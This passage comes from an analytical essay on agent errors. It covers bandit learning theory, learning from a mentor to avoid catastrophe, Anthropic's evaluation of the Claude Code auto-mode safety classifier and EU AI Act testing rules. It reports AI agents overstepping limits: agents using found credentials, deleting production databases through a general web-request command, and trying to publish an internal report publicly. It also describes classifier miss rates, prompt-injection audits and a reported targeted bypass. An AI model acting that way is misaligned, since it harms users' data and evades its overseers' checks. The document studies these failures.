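In real use, irreversible calls cluster because they depend on the agent's job. A customer service agent may send emails all day, while a coding agent mostly reads and edits files, which its user can often restore from an earlier version. Anthropic couldn't link calls into whole tasks, so its data don't show how strongly irreversible calls cluster. If they all fell in one task out of ten, about 8% of the calls in those tasks would be irreversible, and nearly every such task would include at least one. About 10% of all tasks would then include an irreversible call, instead of 80%, although the average would still be 1.6 such calls per task.

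Protection is easier when risky actions are clustered in a few tools, because a developer can require approval for the tools that send messages, move money or delete stored data, and let the agent do the rest of its work without interruption. A rule that covered only the official tools would not have stopped PocketOS's agent, which deleted the database with a general-purpose command for sending web requests. The system that holds the data has to require the approval, as Crane argued after the deletion, and in a form that the agent can't complete by itself.

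## How much error learning requires, and what changes when errors are permanent

Engineers can limit the damage from an agent's mistakes, but an agent that learns by trial still has to make some. For simple problems, statisticians have worked out roughly how many it must make, and for ordinary failures the number is surprisingly small. When errors are permanent, learning by trial offers no useful guarantee, so the agent needs another source of information, such as a person it can ask.

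### Regret and the bandit problem

Suppose the coding agent's developer has two versions of it and doesn't know which is better. Each task that goes to the worse version risks an unnecessary failure, but a developer who gives up on a version too early may permanently choose the worse one. Mathematicians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a slot machine with several arms that pay out at different, unknown rates. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, give the example of doctors treating a long sequence of patients with treatments whose effects they don't yet know.

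Regret is the reward that a learner loses by not choosing the best option every time. If each success counts as 1, the regret over T tasks is

regret = Tμ* − E[number of successes],

where μ* is the success rate of the best option. With success rates of 95% and 90%, every task that goes to the worse version costs 0.05 successes on average. Regret leaves out the failures that even the best version would have had, here 50,000 in a million tasks.

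### The Lai–Robbins bound

Lai and Robbins proved that when T is large, a good learner must try the worse option at least about

ln T / KL

times. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how easily results tell the two options apart. If the worse option succeeds with probability p and the best with probability q, then

KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

For success rates of 90% and 95%, the KL divergence is about 0.0207. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so in a million tasks the learner has to try the worse version about 670 times (13.8 / 0.0207), which causes about 33 extra failures.

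The logarithm appears because bad luck can mislead a learner. After m trials, the chance that the better version would have produced such a poor record is roughly e^(−m × KL). A learner that wrongly gives up on that version loses out on nearly all of the remaining tasks. To keep this risk from dominating its losses, the learner has to reduce the chance to about 1/T, which takes about ln T / KL trials. A billion tasks would require about 1,000 trials, only 50% more than a million tasks would.

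A "good" learner here is one whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T, whatever the true success rates are. This rules out always using the first version, which causes no regret if that version is better but a great deal if it is worse.

Smaller differences take more trials to detect and cause more extra failures along the way. If the worse version succeeds 94% of the time instead of 90%, the learner needs about 13,900 trials of it in a million tasks, with 139 extra failures. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives inequalities for KL which imply that halving a small gap roughly quadruples the trials and doubles the extra failures. For a month of 10,000 tasks, the formula gives about 9,300 trials of the worse version, so the developer couldn't expect to identify the better version in time to benefit much that month.

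By the same formula, when failures are rarer, the learner needs more tasks to tell two versions apart, but about as many failures. Suppose one version deletes a database in one task out of 10,000 and the other in two. In a million tasks, the learner would need about 358,000 trials of the worse version, which would cause about 36 extra deletions. That is close to the 33 extra failures in the first example because the worse version fails twice as often as the better one in both cases. Deleting 36 databases would be too much harm to accept in order to learn which version is better, even though misplacing about as many files would be acceptable.

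Lai and Robbins also describe a method that reaches the bound. For each option, the learner calculates an upper confidence bound, roughly the highest success rate still plausible given the results so far. It normally uses the option with the best record, but tries another if that option's upper confidence bound is at least as high as the leader's estimated success rate. The bound for a neglected option rises slowly as the total number of tasks grows, so the learner returns to it now and then.

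### How far to trust the number

The bound is asymptotic, meaning that it holds as T grows without limit. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, show that regret at first grows almost in proportion to the number of trials, while the learner can't yet tell the options apart. The logarithmic phase comes last, and in practice a learner with many options may never reach it. Before then, regret can be well below the bound, as it was in their simulation of six options with success rates between 0.5% and 5%. They also found that the formula needs a correction of the order of ln(ln T), which is about 2.6 for a million tasks. Subtracting 2.6 from ln T, which is 13.8, would reduce the 670 trials to about 540. The figure of 33 extra failures is therefore a guide to the order of magnitude. Ren and Zhang (2024), in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*,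 prove upper limits on regret that hold for finite numbers of trials and whose leading term matches the Lai–Robbins formula.

A learner with a low average number of failures can also have a small chance of an enormous loss. If the better version has an unlucky start, the learner may abandon it for a very long time. In the first example, using the worse version for all million tasks would cause 50,000 extra failures. If that happened in one run out of 10,000, it would add only five failures to the average. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) proves that learners designed to reach the bound necessarily have this heavy-tailed regret, and that their regret can grow much faster than expected if the assumed model is slightly wrong. More exploration makes extreme losses less likely but increases the average number of failures. A developer with one product gets only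 one run, so it may reasonably accept a higher average to reduce the risk of an extreme loss.

### Saving up before exploring

An ordinary bandit learner experiments most at the beginning, when it knows least. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new web pages but can't afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any point. They require the learner to satisfy

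total expected reward after t rounds ≥ (1 − α)μ₀t, for every t,

where μ₀ is the average reward of a trusted default option and α is the fraction that the company is willing to lose. Wu and colleagues call the amount by which the learner exceeds this minimum its budget.

If the trusted version of the coding agent completes 98% of its tasks and α is 1%, the minimum is 97.02%. Each task given to the trusted version adds 0.98 − 0.9702 = 0.0098 to the budget. An untested version might always fail, so giving it a task could use 0.9702 of the budget. The learner must therefore give the trusted version 99 tasks before it can safely try the new one once. When the learner has good evidence that the new version succeeds at least 90% of the time, each further trial uses at most 0.0702, so it needs about seven trusted tasks per trial. When there is good evidence that the success rate is above 97.02%,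 further trials use none of the budget.

The algorithm, Conservative UCB, first picks the option with the highest upper confidence bound. It then cautiously estimates what its budget would be if it used that option, and uses the default instead if the budget might become negative. It revalues its past trials as evidence accumulates, so good results free up budget for more exploration.

This is close to an error budget. In the example, the learner may fail 2.98% of its tasks, as it could with an SLO of 97.02%. But a Google team can use its whole budget on the first day of a period, whereas this learner starts with no budget and must build one up by using the trusted version. The scheme also makes explicit that, of the 2.98 percentage points of tolerated failure, 2 are the trusted version's own failures and 0.98 are allowed for exploration.

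This caution slows learning. The simplest approach, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, is to build up enough error budget to cover the worst case before exploring. If the worst-case regret over a million tasks were about 1,000 (the square root of a million, ignoring constant factors), the coding agent would have to use the trusted version for about 100,000 tasks first, or ten months. Conservative UCB starts exploring much sooner. Its caution adds regret roughly proportional to K/(αμ₀), where K is the number of alternatives, so halving α doubles the added regret. Wu and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. In their simulations with α = 0.1, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as a learner without the constraint.

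The budget never expires, which could be dangerous. After 100,000 tasks with the trusted version, the agent would have saved up 980 successes, enough to fail about 1,000 tasks in a row without breaking the rule. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter rule that applies to each round separately, so a good record can't offset a later burst of failures. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the reward the learner actually collects rather than its expected reward, so bad luck counts too.

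*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that returning to the trusted version may not help immediately if earlier actions have lasting effects. Even a good coding agent, for instance, will struggle in a codebase that its replacement has broken. Conservative bandits also assume that one bad choice can do only limited harm. In the example, a deleted database uses 0.9702 of the budget, the same as a misplaced file.

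### When one error can end everything

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) use "catastrophe" to mean any irreparable harm, from a serious medical error to an attack on critical infrastructure. They observe that nearly all learning theory assumes no single mistake is too harmful, and that most learning algorithms essentially try everything to see what works.

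The first bandit example shows what goes wrong without that assumption. If each of the 670 trials of the worse version had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 99.9%. The number of these trials keeps growing with T, so a catastrophe becomes almost certain over a long enough period.

The usual goal in learning theory is for the average regret per task to approach zero, but that is no protection here. An agent with a 1% chance of catastrophe per task over 10,000 tasks, and only 0.1% over a million, improves on average. Yet the expected number of catastrophes rises from 100 to 1,000. Plaut and colleagues instead want the total chance of catastrophe to approach the mentor's as the number of tasks grows. If μₜ is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in task t, given that none has happened before, the chance of getting through all the tasks is

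μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

No method can reliably avoid permanent errors by trial alone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the agent cannot tell beforehand which is which. Trying either action commits it permanently. Some definitions of regret would even count an agent in Hell as successful, because every action there is equally bad.

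### Asking a mentor ever more rarely

An agent can avoid this trap if it can ask a mentor to show it what to do in the current situation. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that the agent never sees the risk of its actions and learns only from the mentor's answers. They want the agent to become almost as safe as the mentor while asking about a shrinking share of its tasks.

A mentor alone isn't enough. They prove that, in general, an agent that asks for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. In their construction, situations fall into many groups, and knowing the right action in one group doesn't help the agent find the right action in another. An agent that faces a million tasks spread evenly over 10,000 groups and asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 groups, and about half of those guesses are wrong. Even if a wrong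 guess has, on average, only a one in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is less than one in 50,000.

The guarantee therefore needs two more assumptions. First, the mentor's action for one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Formally, if an agent in situation x takes the mentor's action for situation x′ instead of the mentor's action for x, safety changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some constant L. Second, the mentor's policy must belong to a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn.

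The algorithm gives a weight to each policy in the set, or in a smaller set that approximates it. It queries the mentor on randomly chosen tasks and lowers the weights of policies that would have acted differently from the mentor. On other tasks, it picks a policy according to the weights and takes that policy's action only if the mentor chose the same action in a similar enough situation. Otherwise, it queries the mentor.

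The random questions keep wrong actions uncommon, and the similarity check keeps the risk of each one small. The added risk is at most the number of wrong actions times the largest risk of any one of them. Plaut and colleagues choose the frequency of questions and the required similarity so that both this product and the share of tasks that need a question approach zero as the number of tasks grows.

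The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that must also do useful work and whose actions affect the situations they face later. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place but makes their own choices, so an agent in Hell scores badly if the mentor would have reached Heaven. Over time, the agent's average reward approaches or exceeds the mentor's.

But the agent may need help for an impractically long time. The 2025 paper's limit on the share of tasks that need a question falls roughly as

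T^(−1/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, one dimension brings the share down to 10% after 10,000 tasks. With ten dimensions, it is still about 53% after a million tasks and reaches 10% only after 10²² tasks. A coding agent's situation surely needs more than ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that an initial set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

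### Doing nothing when nobody can help

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider an agent that has no mentor but already has a policy that works well in familiar situations. At each step, it can follow this policy or do nothing. Doing nothing gives a reward of zero and teaches the agent nothing. Acting gives a reward of at most 1 but can cause a loss of any size, although the reward changes only gradually between similar situations.

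Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only within a certain distance of familiar situations, where the possible loss is limited because rewards change gradually. It divides this region into small cells and stops acting in a cell once acting there turns out to be harmful. They prove that its average regret approaches zero if situations keep arriving independently from the same distribution. They also prove that an agent that always acts on its first task, however unfamiliar, can have infinite expected regret. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee good results.

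This approach has two weaknesses for agents in production. It works only if doing nothing is safe, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. It also adds up rewards across tasks, so enough later successes can make up for any loss. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is permanent in an absolute sense.

### Where deployed agents break the assumptions

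Every method that has an agent act only in familiar situations depends on measuring similarity correctly. Two deletion commands may differ only in an identifier, which refers to a test database in one and live data in the other. An agent that compares their text would find them almost identical, although the first is harmless and the second disastrous. A good description of the two situations would place them far apart, as Plaut and colleagues would point out, but it would have to include what the identifier refers to. The agent may not know that, and PocketOS's agent apparently did not. According to the 2025 paper, reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still a major open problem.

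Users also change what they want, but the theory assumes a mentor with a fixed policy. A programmer may tell the agent to reset a database in March, when it contains only test data, and be horrified if the agent does the same in June. Bandit learners have a similar problem if success rates change. If the better of two versions changed every month, the coding agent's developer would have to start learning again each time. The Lai–Robbins formula gives about 22 extra failures for each month's 10,000 tasks, or about 2,200 over 100 months. If the better version stayed the same, it would give about 33 for all million tasks.

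Harms that appear late affect the methods differently. A bandit learner needs to see the result of each trial. If failures take 60 days to discover, the coding agent will have done another 20,000 tasks based on results that looked better than they were. An agent that learns from a mentor doesn't need to see results, so the mathematics still holds despite the delay. But the mentor has to recognise a dangerous action before anyone has seen its effects, which is hard for something like a security flaw that is discovered only a year later.

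The theory allows for mentors who make mistakes, but it guarantees only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor. If the mentor's own choices cause a catastrophe in one task out of 10,000, an agent that imitates the mentor perfectly has a 63% chance of causing at least one in a month of 10,000 tasks. The theory also assumes that the mentor decides independently what to do. A busy user typically sees the agent's proposal and approves or rejects it, which presumably makes a plausible mistake easier to miss. Plaut and colleagues think that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, it may be better not to deploy the agent.

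## Claude Code's auto mode: a published rate of missed dangerous actions

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users before running most commands, and they approved 93% of the requests, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026). The company worried that people had stopped reading what they approved. In March 2026 it introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model decides whether a command may run. It also published the model's miss rate, the share of dangerous actions that the model lets through, and argued that the rate was acceptable.

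### How auto mode decides

Anthropic designed the check mainly for what it calls overeager behaviour, in which an agent tries to help but goes further than the user would allow. The agent might use a credential it happened to find, as PocketOS's agent did a month later, or delete something that seemed to be in the way.

Actions that Anthropic considers safe, such as reading files, run immediately. The rest go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each one. Its fast first stage gives a yes or no and errs toward blocking. If it blocks an action, a second stage reasons carefully about the action and makes the final decision. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

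When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, users can't change these limits.

The limits work like a small error budget for each session, because the agent loses autonomy once too many of its actions have been blocked. But they count only the actions the classifier blocked, including false alarms, so a dangerous action it misses doesn't use any of the budget.

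### What the careful stage costs

Anthropic tested the classifier on its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code, on real overeager actions from their sessions, and on synthetic attempts to send private data outside the company:

| | False alarms (10,000 ordinary actions) | Misses (52 real overeager actions) | Misses (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
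| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The careful stage reduced false alarms from about 850 to 40, but it also allowed some dangerous actions that the fast stage had caught. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from real attempts to run dangerous commands that went beyond what the user had authorised.

The 17% miss rate represents nine of 52 actions, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The increase from 6.6% amounts to only five or six more missed actions. The 6.6% doesn't match a whole number of misses out of 52, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. It may be an average of several runs, but Anthropic doesn't explain it.

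The sample of 52 also includes only actions that an employee refused at the time or that someone flagged afterwards. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing, and the classifier may be better or worse at catching those.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that did more good than harm. Blocking every irreversible action, which Anthropic estimates at about 0.8% of all actions, would not work either, because users presumably want most of them. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a miss rate of 81.0% on deliberately ambiguous tasks. The paper attributes this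 rate to a very different workload rather than to an error in Anthropic's figure.

Whether the careful stage is worthwhile depends on what a miss costs compared with a false alarm. Let D be the share of actions that are dangerous, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. The careful stage removes 0.081 false alarms per safe action and adds 0.104 misses per dangerous one, so it pays when

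(1 − D) × 0.081 × F > D × 0.104 × M.

Anthropic hasn't published D. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the careful stage is worth using as long as a miss does less harm than about 7,800 false alarms. A false alarm usually only causes a retry. If that takes half a minute, 7,800 of them take 65 hours. In the earlier example, each misplaced file wasted half an hour and the deleted database wasted 1,000 hours, so the careful stage is worth using for misplaced files but not for the database. A single setting for both kinds of failure will be too strict for misplaced files or too lenient for deleted databases.

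False alarms can also drive people to turn off the check. If a share x of users did so because of the fast stage's false alarms, the overall miss rate would be 0.066(1 − x) + x, which exceeds 17% once x is above about 11%. A stricter check that led more than one user in nine to switch it off would therefore let through more dangerous actions than the one Anthropic chose. This is a realistic danger, since by the summer of 2026 a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all permission requests.

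### A test with 1,053 people

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team plans. Its main evidence, presented in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), was a comparison with people. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

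The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). The classifier blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both caught 137 and both missed 110. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the share caught only from the classifier's 89.0% to 89.6%.

Chance can't explain a gap this large, but the setting might explain part of it. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a wrong approval would have had no consequences for them. People tend to be less careful in security experiments when they play a role than when their own passwords are at risk. But the testers may also have been more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. To match the classifier, real developers would have to catch about six and a half times as many dangerous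 commands as the testers did.

A more serious problem is that all the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas most of the misses Anthropic examined in March were mistakes about what the user had consented to. A developer working on their own project knows what they meant by a request, but a tester on an unfamiliar project has to guess. The study therefore tested people on recognising danger, which the classifier does well, and gave them little chance to use their main advantage over it, knowing what they meant.

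The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same, so the number of requests probably caused some of the testers' inattention. Anthropic reports that users now approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work. The approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe.

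A survey of developers supports Anthropic's view that real users don't read requests closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers in safety-critical settings reported doing so more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action. The survey relied on self-reports and did not measure how many dangerous actions developers missed.

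### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had already flagged for review. All came from accounts that let the company use their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10. A 0 is a fully reversible action that affects only the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 is harm to a production system, such as deleting rows from a live database, and a 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. The model also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

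Among flagged sessions, harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a lower rate in auto mode at every severity level it tested. A severity threshold like this keeps serious harm separate from minor failures, unlike the weights proposed in *Evaluation Blindness*.

These percentages don't show how often serious harm happens in either mode, because Anthropic hasn't published how many sessions it flagged or how many there were in total. If there were 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the software flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions, about six of the flagged manual sessions and seven of the flagged auto mode sessions would contain serious harm. Auto mode would look safer in Anthropic's comparison despite having slightly more sessions with serious harm. This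 would happen if the software flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

People also choose a mode to suit their work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. If others do the same, manual sessions will involve more live systems, where harm of severity 7 is possible. Anthropic could have avoided this problem by randomly assigning new users to one mode or the other.

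The grades are uncertain too. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 models graded coding sessions on a similar scale from 1 to 10. In one session, an agent asked only to fix a bug and write tests ran a whole production process and made hard-to-reverse changes to live data. The reference score was 8, but the model scores Apollo lists for this session range from 2 to 7, and two of the better Claude models gave it 5. Claude models generally scored harm lower than the others. Anthropic hasn't named the model it used for grading. If it was a Claude model, it may have scored some serious incidents below 7, though the comparison could still be fair if it did so equally in both groups. Apollo's reference scores also came from models, so they are an imperfect standard.

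Counting blocks is a poor way to measure how much harm the check prevents. As evidence that auto mode is useful, Vorwerck also cites Gusto's finding that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included at least one block. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one block. If only one action in 10,000 is dangerous, about 98% of all blocks would be false alarms.

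Anthropic also gives three examples from its own offices in which auto mode worked. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode stopped it and asked the user what to do. If the report had been published, removing it afterwards might have been too late, as with the result that OpenAI's model posted on GitHub. But three successes chosen by Anthropic can't show how often the check fails.

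### Who audited the check, and who paid

Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI models for safety, ran a two-week trial in which it inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded, along with recommendations. Anthropic improved the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic never saw. The new classifier caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

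Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% may understate the miss rate on new attacks, because it includes attacks Anthropic used to make its improvements. If the unseen set also started at 12%, the changes would have left it at about 7.8% (half of 12%, plus 2% of the other 88%). Anthropic warns that neither the 12% nor the 7% applies to real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

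All these percentages come from Anthropic. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) confirms that Apollo carried out the trial and that Anthropic adopted its recommendations, but gives no miss rates. Neither company states in its account who paid for the trial. Apollo develops software for monitoring agents and invites other developers to arrange similar tests, so it may have a commercial interest in good relations with the companies it audits.

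Anthropic commissioned the other outside audit, by Trajectory Labs. It tested indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. Trajectory Labs withheld its 72 scenarios from Anthropic and tried each one ten times against each model. None of the 720 attempts per model succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode.

By the 3/n rule, no successes in 720 attempts would put the true rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But this assumes the attempts were independent, and each of the 72 scenarios was attempted ten times. If the result depends mostly on the scenario, n is closer to 72 and the limit rises to about 4%. Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an earlier Claude model, so they were not tailored to the models tested.

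The test is even weaker evidence of what auto mode adds. Without it, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. If that average covers the same three models, two of 2,160 attempts succeeded, compared with none in auto mode. Chance could easily explain the difference, so the low success rate is mostly due to the models themselves.

Later in August, wunderwuzzi (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the zero success rate did not hold for a targeted attack, based on a small sample. The software developer Simon Willison had already asked for more independent confirmation. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the check works better than asking people to approve every action, but points out that it still let through 11% of the planted commands.

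### Whether beating people is enough

In March, Anthropic called the 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved every action. In August, it instead compared auto mode with the average user and made auto mode the default for both groups.

An average can hide large differences between users. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether everyone catches about one in seven or whether one person in seven catches nearly all of them. If auto mode caught 89% of dangerous commands, a user who caught 95% would miss more than twice as many by switching to it. But the classifier also blocked 137 of the 143 dangerous commands that testers refused, which suggests that even careful people would usually be safe in auto mode when a command is clearly dangerous.

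The comparison also leaves out how much more work an agent does when nobody interrupts it. If the agent attempts k times as many dangerous actions in auto mode, then with the testers' figures auto mode still lets fewer through as long as 0.11k is less than 0.864, which means k must be below about 7.9. With a 17% miss rate and users who catch half of all dangerous actions, k must be below about 2.9. Anthropic reports that companies' auto mode users submit about 25% more code changes for review. If dangerous actions rise in proportion, k is about 1.25, well within both limits. But users may also give the agent riskier work, which a count of code changes wouldn't show.

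Comparing the classifier with people can show that it is an improvement, but not that the remaining harm is tolerable. If the coding agent with 10,000 tasks a month attempts ten seriously dangerous actions in that time, people like the testers would let through about 8.6, and the classifier between 1.1 and 1.7. Even 1.1 a month is far too many if any of those actions would permanently destroy a customer's data. Doing better than people also gets easier as they become less attentive, and Anthropic influences their attention by deciding how many requests Claude Code shows them.

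A sandbox, which restricts the agent's access to files and networks by fixed rules rather than a model's judgement, might be better than either. Willison (2026) preferred this option in *Auto mode for Claude Code* in March. Anthropic agrees that sandboxes are safe but considers them hard to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs network access breaks the isolation. This argument about convenience is fair and matters most for low-stakes work, where people would abandon an inconvenient sandbox, but it is weaker for an agent with access to a production database.

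Anthropic seems to accept this limit. When it made auto mode the default, it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. But in one study, human reviewers missed 86% of dangerous commands. The advice makes sense if people who review a few important changes pay much closer attention than people who click through hundreds of requests. The rejected plans suggest that closer attention is possible, but the testers caught only 17% even early in a session, so showing fewer requests won't be enough. Reviewers also need time, knowledge of the system, and a reason to think something might be wrong.

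Careful human review would help most if it were added to the classifier. If the classifier misses 11% of dangerous actions and a careful person independently catches 80% of those, only 2.2% get through. But Claude Code normally uses either the classifier or manual approval, so a user who follows Anthropic's advice and switches to manual approval for their riskiest work loses the classifier's protection there. With these figures, that user would miss 20% of dangerous actions, compared with 11% in auto mode.

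The 52 overeager actions came from Anthropic's own employees' use of Claude Code, so the company bore the risk of the failures it used to test the check. Anthropic also chose the miss rate, but customers and anyone whose data they hold now bear most of the risk from the actions the check misses. Customers can tighten the check with their own rules or turn it off, but many people never change a default. By December 2026, Anthropic had made auto mode the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

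## Legal limits on live trials and on systems that keep learning

Anthropic decided for itself what miss rate to accept in auto mode, but the law limits that choice for developers of some other AI systems. The European Union's AI Act restricts how developers may test high-risk systems on real people. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve in advance how a medical device may change after it goes on sale. Like an error budget, both limit failures before they happen, but neither sets how many failures a developer is allowed.

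### Testing high-risk systems on real people

The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its purpose. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, with exceptions for systems that pose no significant risk. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk. Suppose a company has built an agent that reads job applications and rejects the weaker ones, and wants to try it on real applicants before selling it.

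Under Article 60, the company must write a testing plan that covers the test's aims, methods, location, population, duration and monitoring. It submits the plan to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules this out, so a plan could be approved without anyone at the authority having read it.

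The test may last six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority first. This limits how many people the test exposes to the agent, but also how much the company can learn. If the agent handles 1,000 applications a month for a year without a serious failure, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 4,000 under the 3/n rule. At that rate, a million later applications would result in 250 serious failures.

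*Article 61* requires the company to obtain each participant's informed consent beforehand. The company must explain the test's purpose, conditions and likely inconvenience, and tell them that they can refuse or withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged. Police may test a system without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, provided that the test has no negative effect on the people involved. Police register their tests in a non-public part of the EU database.

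Article 60 also requires that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. This is the closest the Act comes to restricting live trials to recoverable failures. The company could comply by having a person review every rejection before the job is filled. It is less clear whether reversing a decision also means undoing its effects. For example, OpenAI reversed its model's submission to a public contest by closing it, but other entrants still had the idea.

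Qualified people must oversee the test, and the company must report any serious incident. The Act defines a serious incident as a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Illegal discrimination by the hiring agent could therefore count. Reports are usually due within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and the most disruptive incidents. The company must also mitigate the problem immediately. If it doesn't, it must suspend the test until it has, or end it. The authority can also suspend or end the test.

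These rules work roughly like an error budget that allows no serious incidents and any number of minor ones. But a company that has a serious incident may continue the test if it quickly finds a plausible fix, at least until the authority intervenes.

### What applies now

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, extended Article 60 to more products and postponed many of the Act's other duties:

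| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Real-world testing and consent (Articles 60, 60a and 61) | 2 August 2026 |
| Reporting of serious incidents (Article 73) | 2 August 2026 |
| Requirements for the high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Because of this order, the company can sell its hiring agent in the EU until December 2027 without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, but if it tests the agent first, it needs an approved plan and the consent of every participant. Data protection and discrimination law still apply. The rules that define which systems are high-risk are also postponed, so it is debatable how firmly Article 60 binds anyone in the meantime.

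Systems already on sale when the requirements take effect will mostly be exempt until their design changes significantly. An agent that its developer retrains every few hours, as Cursor did with Composer, might lose this exemption sooner than one that stays unchanged.

Before the Omnibus, Article 60 covered only the uses in Annex III. It now also covers products such as medical devices and toys. For another group, which includes cars, aircraft and now machinery, the new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to allow tests. A state that allows them must adopt most of Article 60's conditions, including consent and oversight, but not the condition on reversing the system's decisions. This omission may be justified, since some decisions, such as a car's decision not to brake, cannot be reversed, but the Act therefore does not require this protection for some of the products most likely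 to injure someone.

The Omnibus also gives member states until August 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which authorities supervise the development and testing of new systems. In a sandbox, the authority may waive the time limit and the specific condition on protecting vulnerable people.

### Agents that fall outside the rules

Most of the agents in the earlier cases fall outside Article 60. Annex III doesn't list ordinary coding, so the article wouldn't have covered the agents that deleted the databases of Jason Lemkin and PocketOS. It wouldn't have covered ChatGPT's flattery either, because OpenAI offered ChatGPT as a general assistant, even though some users relied on it for medical advice.

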